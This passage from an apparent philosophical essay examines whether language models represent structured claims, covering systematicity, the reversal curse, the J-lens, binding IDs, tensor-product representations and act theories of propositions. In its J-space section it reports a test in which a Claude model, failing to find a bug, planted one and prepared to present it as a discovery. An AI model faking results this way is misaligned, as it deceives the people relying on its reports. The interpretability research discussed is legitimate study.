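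The proposal has difficulties, some of which Mácha raises himself. There would be vastly more propositions than the roughly 50,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary. Wittgenstein also came to doubt that his atomic propositions were independent, because something that has a quality to one degree can't also have it to another. Mácha therefore treats independence as an ideal for engineers to approximate, but geometry limits how closely they can. A space with n dimensions has room for at most n mutually orthogonal directions, so an activation of a few thousand numbers could keep only a few thousand propositions completely separate. Many more directions fit if they overlap slightly, but overlap brings back the interference that the proposal was supposed to remove.

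The proposal also has a drawback that bears on unity. Suppose "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" each get a vector, at right angles to each other. Nothing in the two vectors marks them as being about the same people. The network would not confuse the order, but only because neither claim has any constituents to combine. Learning to represent the first claim would not help it represent the second.

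### The argument from systematicity

Critics of neural networks have pointed out that minds are not like this. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that a has the relation R to b can also think that b has R to a. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this the systematicity of thought. They explained it by proposing that thoughts have parts, and that the two thoughts about John and the girl combine the same parts by the same rule.

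The networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind consisted of simple units, joined by connections through which activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in another. A network with a unit for each whole claim could have one for "John loves the girl" and none for "the girl loves John", and nothing about networks would rule this out. If the network instead had units for John, loving and the girl, both claims would activate the same three units. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that association alone doesn't guarantee that a network can handle both claims, whereas a system that builds thoughts from parts can do so automatically. They did not deny that someone could wire up a network that handled both.

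Current language models can usually say who treated whom after reading either of the doctor sentences. A bare list of active concepts couldn't support two different answers, so this is evidence that the models have more than a list. It doesn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, who could say that training has produced a system that combines parts. A defender of the list view could reply that the sentence is still in the prompt, so the model could find the answer by looking up which noun came before "treated". Ruling this out would require asking about something the model learned in training and can't look up in the prompt.

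Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported experiments of that kind in *The Reversal Curse* in 2023. They trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. GPT-4, then the leading model, could name a celebrity's parent in 79 per cent of cases but could name the celebrity when given the parent in only 33 per cent.

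These figures are now out of date. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues showed that training on reversed copies of the text largely removes the problem. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that models that fail at such reversals after fine-tuning do well when the same statements are in the prompt. The failure therefore seems to depend on how training stores a fact, not on what a model can represent when it reads one.

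The reversal curse also differs from the phenomenon Fodor and Pylyshyn described. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" and "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" state the same fact, while the two doctor sentences state different facts. A model that can name Cruise's mother but not Pfeiffer's son has stored something it can't retrieve from Pfeiffer's name. This supports the reply to Mácha that a wrong answer can come from a failure of retrieval. But his side can fairly respond that something retrievable only from "Tom Cruise" looks more like an association with a name than a claim about two people.

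### Why feature decompositions give lists

A sparse autoencoder's decomposition of an activation seems to fit the view that networks hold only concepts. For "The doctor treated the nurse" the result might be

0.9 · doctor + 0.7 · treating + 0.8 · nurse

If the features stand only for concepts, the reversed sentence gives a sum of the same three directions. The strengths may differ, with the nurse perhaps at 0.9 and the doctor at 0.8, but the decomposition has no rule for interpreting that difference. It could reflect who did the treating or which word came last. The two sums would contain different features only if some features were specific to roles, such as one for a doctor who does something to someone.

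The sum is also only an approximation of the activation, so two activations with identical lists can still differ. The information about who treated whom could be in the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

Some sparse features do carry information about relations. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to classify the relation between two words, such as whether the second is more general ("dog" and "animal") or more specific ("dog" and "beagle"). In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's best accuracy across layers was 75 per cent when the second word was more general and 84 per cent when it was more specific. Switching at most 1 per cent of the 32,768 sparse features on or off reliably shifted the probe's classification.

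Such features don't seem to be the missing relation, because the sentences in this experiment only put two words side by side, as in "Consider A and B together", and don't claim that either is more general. The features seem to reflect what the model has learned about the pair of words. Diera and Scherp also measured how their changes affected the probe, not the model's own output, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses these features.

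### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published in July by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a method for identifying the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

The method starts from a small change to the residual stream at one layer and token position. This change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at the same position and at later ones. For small changes the effect is roughly linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. The Jacobian varies with the text, so they averaged it over token positions and a thousand prompts:

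J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same or a later position. To get a score for every token in the vocabulary, they apply J to an activation, rescale the result and multiply it by W, the matrix with which the model itself turns final states into token scores:

scores = W · rescale(J · h)

This gives each token its own direction at each layer. Pushing an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to output "spider" now or later. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words.

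There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions together may span the entire space of activations. The J-space is therefore defined more narrowly, as the set of vectors formed by adding together a few of the directions, usually no more than 25, with positive coefficients. In effect, this is a feature decomposition whose features are all words. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations at any layer examined.

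Changing a small part of a network's activation can change its answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears in the J-lens list at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps made the expected new answer the most probable one in 70 per cent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

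For 90 such prompts, they also estimated the model's whole representation of the intermediate concept and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they held the relevant J-space contents fixed.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced a representation of France inside the model with one of China, and the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent changed to match. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, takes this as evidence that the questions all draw on one representation of the country, since changing one of several copies would have left the other answers unchanged. Across the full set of 192 swaps involving countries,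 months, animals and numbers, however, only 76 gave the expected answer, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change.

These swaps show that the concepts matter to the output, which a defender of the list view can accept. They don't show that the model combines concepts into claims, because association could also explain the results. Beijing is strongly associated with both China and capitals, so having both concepts active, in either order, might be enough to produce "Beijing". The same goes for spiders, legs and eight. Each prompt involves only one country or animal, so the experiments don't test whether the model represents who does what to whom.

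Other results make the list look even less like a set of claims. When the researchers gave the model a list of animals whose first entry was "shark", the J-lens output after that word already included "whale" and "submarine". A concept can therefore be on the list before anyone has mentioned it or made a claim about it. When the researchers told the model to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, that concept appeared more often than when they gave no such instruction.

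Some of the findings are harder for Mácha to explain. Gurnee and colleagues found a J-space in a base model, before any post-training, so at least this kind of middle-layer structure doesn't come from later corrections. They also examined a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug, inserted one itself and prepared to present it as a discovery. The J-lens list contained "fake" as the model began to do this. A single word isn't a judgement that a particular claim is false, but its appearance here is hard to reconcile with the view that nothing in the system distinguishes truth from fabrication.

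Gurnee and colleagues say that their method, the J-lens, may miss structure. It has one direction per token, so it would return a list of words however the network organised its concepts. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the concepts are bound together, and they think it plausible that the model assigns them roles or composes them into relations. Even "prompt injection", the name for an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words that the researcher has to combine.

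The network also uses information outside the J-space. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French when asked its language, but kept writing in Spanish when asked to continue it. The network may also use information about roles from outside the J-space. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied other companies' models and could read who did what to whom from the full residual stream but not from the J-space.

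## The view that tying each part to its role makes a claim

The finding by Dawlah and colleagues suggests that at least some models have more than a list of concepts. One view is that information about roles is enough to turn the list into a claim. On this view, a network represents that the doctor treated the nurse by tying "doctor" to the role of the one who treats and "nurse" to the role of the one who is treated, and it needs nothing else to join them.

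### A sentence as a picture

The philosophical counterpart of this view is the picture theory in Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. Suppose "aRb" says that a has the relation R to b. At 3.1432 Wittgenstein recommends this description: *that* "a" stands in a certain relation to "b" says that aRb. On this description, a relation between two names represents a relation between two things. If we instead regard "aRb" as a group of three signs, one for each constituent, we have to ask what joins them.

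Suppose two people agree to report treatments without verbs, by writing the word for whoever gave the treatment above the word for whoever received it. "Doctor" above "nurse" then means that the doctor treated the nurse, and "nurse" above "doctor" means the reverse. Treating has no sign of its own, because the position of one word above the other represents it.

The theory also allows for false claims, which Russell's 1903 theory did not. In the notation, only the names have to stand in a relation, and one name can stand above another whether or not one person treated the other. In a notebook entry from September 1914, Wittgenstein mentions a Paris court that used dolls to represent a car accident. A witness could have arranged the dolls wrongly.

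But the arrangement can't be all that matters. "Doctor" may also stand above "nurse" on a hospital's staff list, without meaning that anyone treated anyone. The words and their arrangement are the same in both cases, and the only difference is the agreement between the two people. So an arrangement makes a claim only given a rule for interpreting it, and something has to apply that rule.

Applying the theory to a network requires finding a relation between its representations that could serve the same function as one word being above another. Adding vectors doesn't provide one, because the sum is the same in any order.

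### Multiplying fillers by roles

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to preserve an arrangement in a sum. His method, the tensor product representation, assigns a vector to each filler and each role, multiplies each filler by its role, and adds the results. Linguists call the one who acts the agent and the one acted on the patient. A minimal example is

doctor = (1, 0), nurse = (0, 1)

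agent = (1, 0), patient = (0, 1)

Adding only the fillers gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) for both doctor sentences. Smolensky's method uses the outer product, written ⊗, which multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the products in a grid. Each row belongs to one of the filler's numbers and each column to one of the role's. The two claims then come out differently:

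```
The doctor treated the nurse:
doctor ⊗ agent + nurse ⊗ patient  =  [1 0]  +  [0 0]  =  [1 0]
                                     [0 0]     [0 1]     [0 1]

The nurse treated the doctor:
nurse ⊗ agent + doctor ⊗ patient  =  [0 0]  +  [0 1]  =  [0 1]
                                     [1 0]     [0 0]     [1 0]
```

We find out who acted by multiplying the matrix by the agent vector, which picks out the first column. This operation, called unbinding, gives (1, 0), the doctor, for the first matrix and (0, 1), the nurse, for the second. The role vectors here are at right angles, but Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that exact unbinding is possible as long as the roles are linearly independent, which means that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

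The example leaves out treating, which is the same in both claims. One way to include it is to add "verb" as a third role, with treating as its filler. This makes treating one more item alongside the doctor and the nurse, which Russell came to think was the mistake in his own theory. Another way is to use roles specific to treating, one for the person who treats and one for the person who is treated. Then treating needs no vector of its own, just as it needed no word in the notation above. But the network would have to learn separate roles for calling, teaching and every other relation, and what it learned about agents in one relation would carry over to another only if the role vectors were similar.

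### Two claims at once

Tensor products run into trouble when a network has to represent several claims. Suppose the doctor treated the nurse and the nurse also treated the doctor. Adding the two matrices gives a matrix of ones. Now suppose instead that the doctor treated herself and the nurse treated himself:

```
Each treated the other:      [1 0]  +  [0 1]  =  [1 1]
                             [0 1]     [1 0]     [1 1]

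Each treated themselves:     [1 1]  +  [0 0]  =  [1 1]
                             [0 0]     [1 1]     [1 1]
```

The totals are identical, so a later layer with only the total couldn't determine which situation the text described. The total shows that both people were agents and both were patients, but not which agent goes with which patient. Tying fillers to roles therefore doesn't ensure that the fillers of a single claim stay together.

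The remedy is an index for each claim. With c₁ and c₂ as index vectors, the first situation becomes

(doctor ⊗ agent + nurse ⊗ patient) ⊗ c₁ + (nurse ⊗ agent + doctor ⊗ patient) ⊗ c₂

If c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0, 1), this is equivalent to storing the two matrices separately. The index separates the claims, much as a full stop separates two sentences, and is not part of either claim. A transformer could also keep claims apart by storing them at different token positions. But the parts of a single claim are usually at different positions too, so the network still needs some way to mark which parts belong together.

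### Tags for what belongs together

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) provided early evidence that language models keep track of situations. The researchers used BART and T5, whose encoders let each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. In one task, a text describes the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions that change them. To test whether the model represented a beaker as containing a certain amount of a certain colour, the researchers wrote that claim as a sentence, ran it through the model's encoder, and trained a classifier to compare the result with the activations for the original text. They looked for the beaker's final contents in the activations at the tokens that gave its initial contents.

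The classifier received each claim already assembled, so this design can show that activations contain information about a situation, but not how a network combines the parts of a claim. A later study, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), makes it less likely that models store a complete record of a situation in one place. It used texts describing seven boxes with up to three objects in each, and probes could not reliably read the contents of all the boxes from the final token's residual stream in Llama-3.1-70B.

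If the parts of a claim sit at different positions, something has to link them. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts which say, for example, that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, followed by a question about which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model gives Alice and France one tag, gives Bob and Thailand another, and answers by finding the country whose tag matches the person's. They call the tags binding IDs, and they think the model simply adds them to its representations of the words:

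activation at "Alice" = Alice + person-tag 0

activation at "France" = France + country-tag 0

Bob and Thailand get person-tag 1 and country-tag 1. Feng and Steinhardt could not observe the tags directly. They estimated the difference between tag 0 and tag 1 by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. By adding this difference to one activation and subtracting it from the other, they could swap the tags while leaving the words alone. If they were right, swapping the countries' tags should make the model place Alice in Bangkok. They measured how often the model, LLaMA 30B, still answered in line with the original text:

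| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is especially good evidence. If the swaps had merely damaged the activations, two swaps should have done more harm than one, but the second swap restored the original answers. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

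The tags don't seem to be specific to countries. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in texts about three people and their countries with tags estimated from other tasks. Tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for tags from the original task and 33 per cent by chance. Tags from short biographies gave only 47 per cent. The researchers also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

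More recently, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on ten binding tasks. They found that retrieving an item by its place in the sequence works well near the beginning and end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models supplement this method with two others, one of which finds an item through the word it is paired with. These results change the explanation of how models link items, but not the conclusion that they do.

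Binding IDs link Alice and Bob to their countries, serving the same purpose as the index did for the two treatments, but they don't mark the role each one plays. Because a person can live in a country but not the reverse, the model never has to distinguish two claims with the same constituents. It can answer every question by finding the country that goes with a person, without representing which one lives in the other.

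### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used these tags in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* to extract statements in logical notation from a model's activations. When the model reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", their method should produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

The method starts with four probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods. For each token, a probe outputs either a value, such as "Greg", or nothing. For each country, occupation or food that the probes find, an algorithm then selects the name whose tag is most similar to its own. This requires knowing which part of the activation space contains the tags, since two activations can be similar for many reasons other than their tags.

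To find that part, the researchers took a text about two people and moved both people's tags to the midpoint between them. They did the same with the countries' tags, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then looked for pairs of changes, x to a name's activation and y to a country's, that together brought the right answer back. If F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answer, the matrix they wanted is

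H = ∂²F / ∂x ∂y

This matrix, H, measures how much the effect of one change depends on the other. Its 50 most important directions, out of 5,120, were enough to swap who lived where. They also worked for a third person, although the researchers had computed H from texts about only two.

The model was Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each test text gave six facts about two people, and the method recovered exactly those six from 97 per cent of texts written from a simple template. This fell to 55 per cent when another model had rewritten the texts as stories, and to 26 per cent when it had translated the stories into Spanish. Many of the failures were partial. The number of correct facts recovered, divided by the number of distinct facts in either the text or the output, averaged 0.99, 0.90 and 0.78 for the three kinds of text. The method never recovered all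 six facts, even from the template texts, when a random 50-dimensional subspace replaced the binding subspace.

When the researchers put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the simple texts, direct questions to the model recovered all six facts only 7 per cent of the time, while the probes recovered them 98 per cent of the time. This bears on Mácha's argument from hallucination. If a model's activations can link the right people to the right jobs even when it gives wrong answers about a text, its wrong answers don't show that it failed to represent those links.

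However, the researchers supply the predicates in the output, and no probe tests for a relation. Every country in these texts is one where somebody lives, so the algorithm outputs LivesIn whenever it finds a country. If a text said that Greg had left Peru, the algorithm could report that he lives there or report nothing about Peru, but it could not report that he left. The method finds only that the model links Greg with Peru. Feng and colleagues leave role-filler binding to later work.

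### A grid of people and relations

A text often says several things about the same person. If Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, a tag that linked Jose to both cities would not distinguish his birthplace from his home. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, therefore looked for two indices at each city name, one for the person and one for the relation, numbered in the order in which the text introduces them. In a text that first says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, the cities have these indices:

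| | First relation (origin) | Second relation (residence) |
|---|---|---|
| First person (Sean) | Phoenix | Perm |
| Second person (Jose) | Austin | Berlin |

In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a regression using only two to five directions at layer 15 predicted both numbers almost perfectly. The activations formed a rough grid like the table when plotted along the two main directions.

To test whether the model used this grid, the researchers asked it what stands to Jose as Perm stands to Sean, while moving the activation for "Berlin" around the plane. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the activation was in its original cell and declined smoothly as it moved away. Shifting the relation index of the example city in the question lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the city under the next relation. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions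 made the model much less accurate, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

This goes further than binding IDs, because the relation affects which city the model retrieves. But the index "second relation" doesn't specify living somewhere, just as a column number in a spreadsheet doesn't specify the column's heading. In another text the second relation might be hating or designing. The grid contains some information about meaning, since jobs that people hold end up closer to each other than to jobs they hate. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the order of each later person's attributes in the text, the indices still largely followed the order in which the relations had first appeared.

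The texts were machine-generated, and each attribute had a single place in the grid. The paper leaves open how a model assigns indices when an entity in one claim becomes an attribute in another. This matters for the doctor and the nurse, since either can be the person described or the person mentioned in the description. A grid with a row for each person would need to put the nurse in the doctor's row for one claim and the doctor in the nurse's row for the other.

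### Sentences whose subject and object can trade places

Zhang and McCoy used sentences in which the constituents really can trade places, such as "the carpenter will see the magician". They combined 77 occupations, which could each be subject or object, with five verbs to produce 29,645 sentences. They then tried to reproduce the model's representation of each sentence from a tensor product:

activation ≈ W · (carpenter ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + magician ⊗ object) + b

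Training adjusts the word vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the constant b to make the approximation as close as possible. For language models, the activation was the one at the full stop in the final layer. The researchers also tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. On new sentences, the approximation explained the following shares of the variance in the activations:

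| Model | Type | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding model | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding model | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding model | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy used the same approximation to derive probes for the subject and object without further training. In Qwen3-8B, the probes identified the subject in 99.7 per cent of sentences and the object in 98.3 per cent. A single activation in a language model can therefore contain enough information to distinguish a sentence from the same sentence with its subject and object swapped.

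The variance figures support the view that the representation of a sentence is roughly a sum of separate contributions from its subject, verb and object. They don't establish that the models use tensor products. The approximation gave each word at least 128 numbers, and there were only 82 words, so W can turn each combination of word and role into any vector. The formula could therefore fit just as well if a model had one vector for the carpenter as subject and an unrelated one for the carpenter as object.

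A better test is whether the approximation extends to new combinations of word and role. Zhang and McCoy trained it on embedding models, leaving out all sentences in which certain nouns were subjects or certain others were objects. It explained 95 per cent of the variance on average for sentences with these combinations, compared with 97 per cent for sentences with familiar ones. This is some evidence for the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, since a word's contribution in one role apparently helps predict its contribution in the other. But the rest of each sentence was usually familiar, which makes the prediction easier, and they did not repeat this test on language models.

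Zhang and McCoy also intervened on the language models. After "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a model should continue with "linguist". If the first sentence has "actor" in place of "linguist", it should continue with "actor". Copying the right activation from one run into the other changes the continuation. Zhang and McCoy then replaced the copied activation with one they constructed by applying the predicted difference between the two subjects. Across layers and token positions, the effects of the constructed and copied activations correlated at 0.9998 or higher in all three models.

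The agreement shows that the predicted differences are accurate enough to replace real ones. It is weaker evidence about the whole claim, because the constructed activation was mostly the model's own, with an adjustment for one noun. An approximation that used unrelated vectors for each word in each role could predict the same adjustment. The researchers had a stronger result for small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. When they replaced the entire hidden state with a constructed one, the networks still produced the correct output 99.97 per cent of the time.

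In the language models, between 26 and 36 per cent of the variance remains unexplained. Some of it may reflect the model's predictions about the text that follows. Some may also depend on the particular combination of subject, verb and object, which the formula leaves out. It gives "carpenter" as subject the same contribution whatever the verb and object are.

### Relations as functions

In the tensor products the relation is one filler among three, and in the grid it is a number. Frege would have objected to both, because he thought the relation itself had gaps for the other constituents to fill. The nearest thing to this in a language model comes from Evan Hernandez and colleagues, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They studied how a model gets from a subject to an object when it completes a statement such as "The capital of France is". For many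 relations, they found that a single affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant, approximates the effect of many layers of computation:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the activation for the subject, France, at an intermediate layer, and o is the final activation from which the model outputs the object, Paris. Each relation has its own W and b, which the researchers estimated from a few examples. They tested 47 relations. In GPT-J, the map's answer matched the model's more than 60 per cent of the time for about half the relations, but the map did very badly on others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive.

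The matrix W is incomplete in something like Frege's sense. It produces nothing until it has a subject vector to multiply, and it needs nothing else to connect it to that subject. Because W is a matrix and France is represented by a vector, one can't simply put France where the relation goes. The feature decomposition of the doctor sentence had no such difference in kind between its constituents. However, W is a summary of what the network's layers do when a prompt mentions the relation, and the network doesn't store it as a separate object.

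The map's output is also the wrong kind of thing to be a claim. Frege distinguished "the capital of ( )" from "( ) is the capital of ( )". Filling the first with France gives a city, while filling the second with Paris and France gives something true. Hernandez's maps are of the first kind. The map for capitals takes France to Paris, which can answer a question but is not a claim. To represent the false claim that Lyon is the capital of France, a network would also have to relate Lyon to the map's output. And a map for "treats" would have no single output, because a doctor can treat any number of people.

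### How far this meets the five requirements

Tying parts to roles works best for explaining order. The two doctor sentences have different tensor products, and Zhang and McCoy's probes could distinguish subjects from objects in the activations of real models.

The view also has a good answer to the objection that roles are just added parts. Russell found that including "referent" and "relatum" in the analysis of a proposition only made the list of parts longer. Adding the role vectors to the fillers has the same problem, since doctor, agent, nurse and patient sum to (2, 2) whoever treated whom. Multiplying each filler by its role avoids this, because the role then affects where in the matrix the filler appears instead of contributing a separate item to the sum. This is close to Wittgenstein's idea that the arrangement of the names combines them.

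It is harder to say whether the result is one claim. An index keeps the doctor, the nurse and the treatment separate from the parts of other claims. But the staff list showed that parts can be arranged without making a claim, and the same could be true of an arrangement in a matrix. A 1 in the doctor's row and the agent's column does not by itself mean that the doctor did the treating. The swap experiments provide evidence beyond the arrangement itself about how the network uses it, because they show that later computation responds to the tags when the model answers a question. It is also unclear whether the parts that researchers can recover by unbinding are parts of the network's own representation.

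This view partly explains how a network can represent a false claim, since the network can construct the matrix for "the doctor treated the nurse" when no treatment took place. But the matrix would be the same if the sentence were a question or a supposition, and a sum of separately bound parts can't by itself give the claim a truth value.

The requirement of sense remains open. If treating can fill the verb role, ordinary multiplication also allows the nurse to fill it, and

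doctor ⊗ subject + nurse ⊗ verb + nurse ⊗ object

is as good a matrix as any other. Wittgenstein could reply that it represents nothing, because nobody has given "nurse" a meaning in that position, just as "the doctor nurse the nurse" contains only familiar words but doesn't say that anything happened. For a network, this reply would require showing that later layers fail to treat the combination as a claim. The experiments on binding do not test this, because their texts combine only things that can sensibly go together, such as people with countries or shapes with colours.

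## The view that unity lies in how a representation is used

Several philosophers hold that a claim exists because a thinker does something with its parts, or because a state guides what a system goes on to do. On these views, no internal arrangement of parts makes a claim by itself. For example, the word "doctor" written above "nurse" reports that a doctor treated a nurse only if people use the arrangement that way.

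### Propositions as acts

*The redundancy of the act* separates the question of what unites the parts of a structured proposition from the question of why any structure can be true or false. A brick wall, for example, is unified but is neither true nor false. Peter Hanks and the philosopher Scott Soames give one answer to both questions. On their view, someone who thinks that the doctor treated the nurse *predicates* treating of the two of them, which means that she represents the doctor as having treated the nurse. The proposition is the type of act she performs. In *Structured propositions as types* (2011), Hanks describes it as a type of action that a speaker performs in uttering a sentence. Two people can share a proposition because they can perform acts of the same type, just as they can whistle the same tune.

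Speaks (2019), in *Cognitive Acts and the Unity of the Proposition*, writes the act of predicating a property F of an object o as PRED⟨F, o⟩. With a relation and two people, this becomes

PRED⟨treating, doctor, nurse⟩

This looks like Russell's notation for judging, but it does better on some of the five requirements. Predicating is something the thinker does with the doctor, treating and the nurse, so it is not an extra thing for her to think about. She can also do it when no treatment took place. It is less clear that the theory explains order, because the notation marks who treated whom by the order of the names, as Russell's did, and the theory relies on our already understanding the difference between the two acts. Speaks thinks a simple act of this kind needs no special account of its unity, any more than the act of putting one thing next to another does. That seems fair, since we don't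 need a further ingredient to explain why putting a cup on a book differs from putting a book on a cup.

### Whether predicating is already judging

Hanks and Soames disagree about whether predicating commits the thinker to anything. Hanks, in *On cancellation* (2019), says that acts of predication are "judgmental or assertoric in character". On his view, anyone who predicates treating of the doctor and the nurse is committed to the doctor's having treated the nurse. But someone who says "Either the doctor treated the nurse or the nurse treated the doctor" predicates treating in both halves, according to Hanks's theory, and asserts neither. Hanks answers that some contexts cancel the commitment, much as performing on stage cancels an actor's commitment to her lines.

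For Soames, predicating is neutral, and someone who only predicates is entertaining the proposition. In a passage quoted by Speaks, he says that to judge is to predicate "in an affirmative manner", accepting the result as a basis for possible action. For example, someone who judges that the doctor treated the nurse becomes disposed to behave towards the nurse as towards other people who have had treatment.

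If predicating carries commitment, it is easy to see how the act can be right or wrong, but something must cancel the commitment whenever a claim appears under "if" or "or". If predicating is neutral, no cancellation is needed, but it is harder to see how an act without commitment could represent the doctor as having done anything. Reiland, in *Propositional Attitudes and Mental Acts*, explains what the two theories share, and he has since proposed a version in which predicating carries commitment but "if" and "or" need no cancellation. Ghalbi, in *Grasping a Proposition and Cancellation*, replies that Reiland still needs cancellation for acts that represent something without commitment.

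The two theories would make different predictions about a network. If Hanks's account carries over, a network that represents the doctor as treating the nurse accepts the claim by default, and a word such as "suppose" has to cancel that acceptance. On Soames's account, the representation could be the same whether the network accepts the claim or only supposes it, and acceptance would be a further state. Experiments that compare asserted with supposed sentences provide evidence about which pattern networks follow.

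### A list of acts

Speaks argues that act theories run into the old problem again. His example is a woman who sees someone on fire in a mirror and doesn't realise that she is looking at herself. "That person is on fire" and "I am on fire" seem to express different propositions, since she could believe one without the other. But in both cases she would predicate being on fire of the same person. To tell the propositions apart, the theory has to include how she thinks of that person. "I am on fire" then becomes a complex act:

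PRED⟨on fire, her⟩ ⊕ thinking of herself as "I" ⊕ thinking of being on fire

The symbol ⊕ combines several acts into one, and Speaks asks what it means. It can't mean merely that a thinker performs all the acts, because she might be thinking "I am late" while predicating being on fire of the person in the mirror. Taking it to mean that she performs one act as a means to another leads to an infinite regress. She would need an intention and a belief about means and ends, both of which have propositions as their contents, and entertaining those propositions would require further intentions and beliefs.

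Speaks also has a counterexample to the appeal to causation, which looks more promising. Suppose seeing the person in the mirror prompts the woman to think about herself, and she then notices that she is on fire. Her thought of the person in the mirror helped cause the predication, but she may never have thought that *that* person is on fire.

The same difficulty affects Soames's account of judgement, which requires both predicating and a disposition to act. A clerk might wonder whether the doctor treated the nurse while billing for the treatment out of habit. He predicates and has the disposition, but he hasn't judged that the doctor treated the nurse. Soames says that the predicating must "involve" forming or activating the disposition, and Speaks asks what this involvement is. Hanks avoids the question for judgement because he takes predicating to be judging, but Speaks expects it to arise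 for other attitudes.

A defender can reply that nobody can predicate treating of the doctor without thinking of him, so thinking of him is an aspect of the same act, not an earlier step. Analyzing the act therefore doesn't turn it into a list of acts. The philosopher Jespersen similarly argues that a proposition is a procedure that specifies how its own parts interact. The procedure is not another part, just as a recipe is not another ingredient. These replies work well for simple predications but less well for the clerk, whose predicating and disposition can occur separately.

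Jespersen's answer suits networks because they carry out procedures without needing intentions. But Speaks's mirror case has a counterpart in networks. An activation for "nurse" can cause a model to answer "the nurse" when asked who the patient was, either because the model represents that the doctor treated the nurse or because "nurse" was the last noun in the sentence. So evidence that a state affects an answer doesn't yet show that it does so in the way a claim would.

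### Content without parts

One way to avoid the problem is to deny that propositions have parts. Speaks points out that only theorists who explain propositions by listing other things need to explain what unites those things. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker doesn't need to, because he takes propositions to be sets of possible worlds. On this view, the two doctor sentences still express different propositions, and a proposition is false if the actual world is not in its set. No set corresponds to "the doctor nurse the nurse", because no possible state of the world would make it true.

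Something still has to connect a thinker to one set rather than another. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes Stalnaker's answer, which defines belief and desire together. Someone believes that P if she tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants, provided that P and her other beliefs are true. She desires that P if she tends to act in ways that would make P true, provided that her beliefs are true. Neither definition mentions constituents. For example, a hospital administrator believes that the doctor treated the nurse if the administrator tends to act in ways that would serve her aims, provided that he did and that her other beliefs are true.

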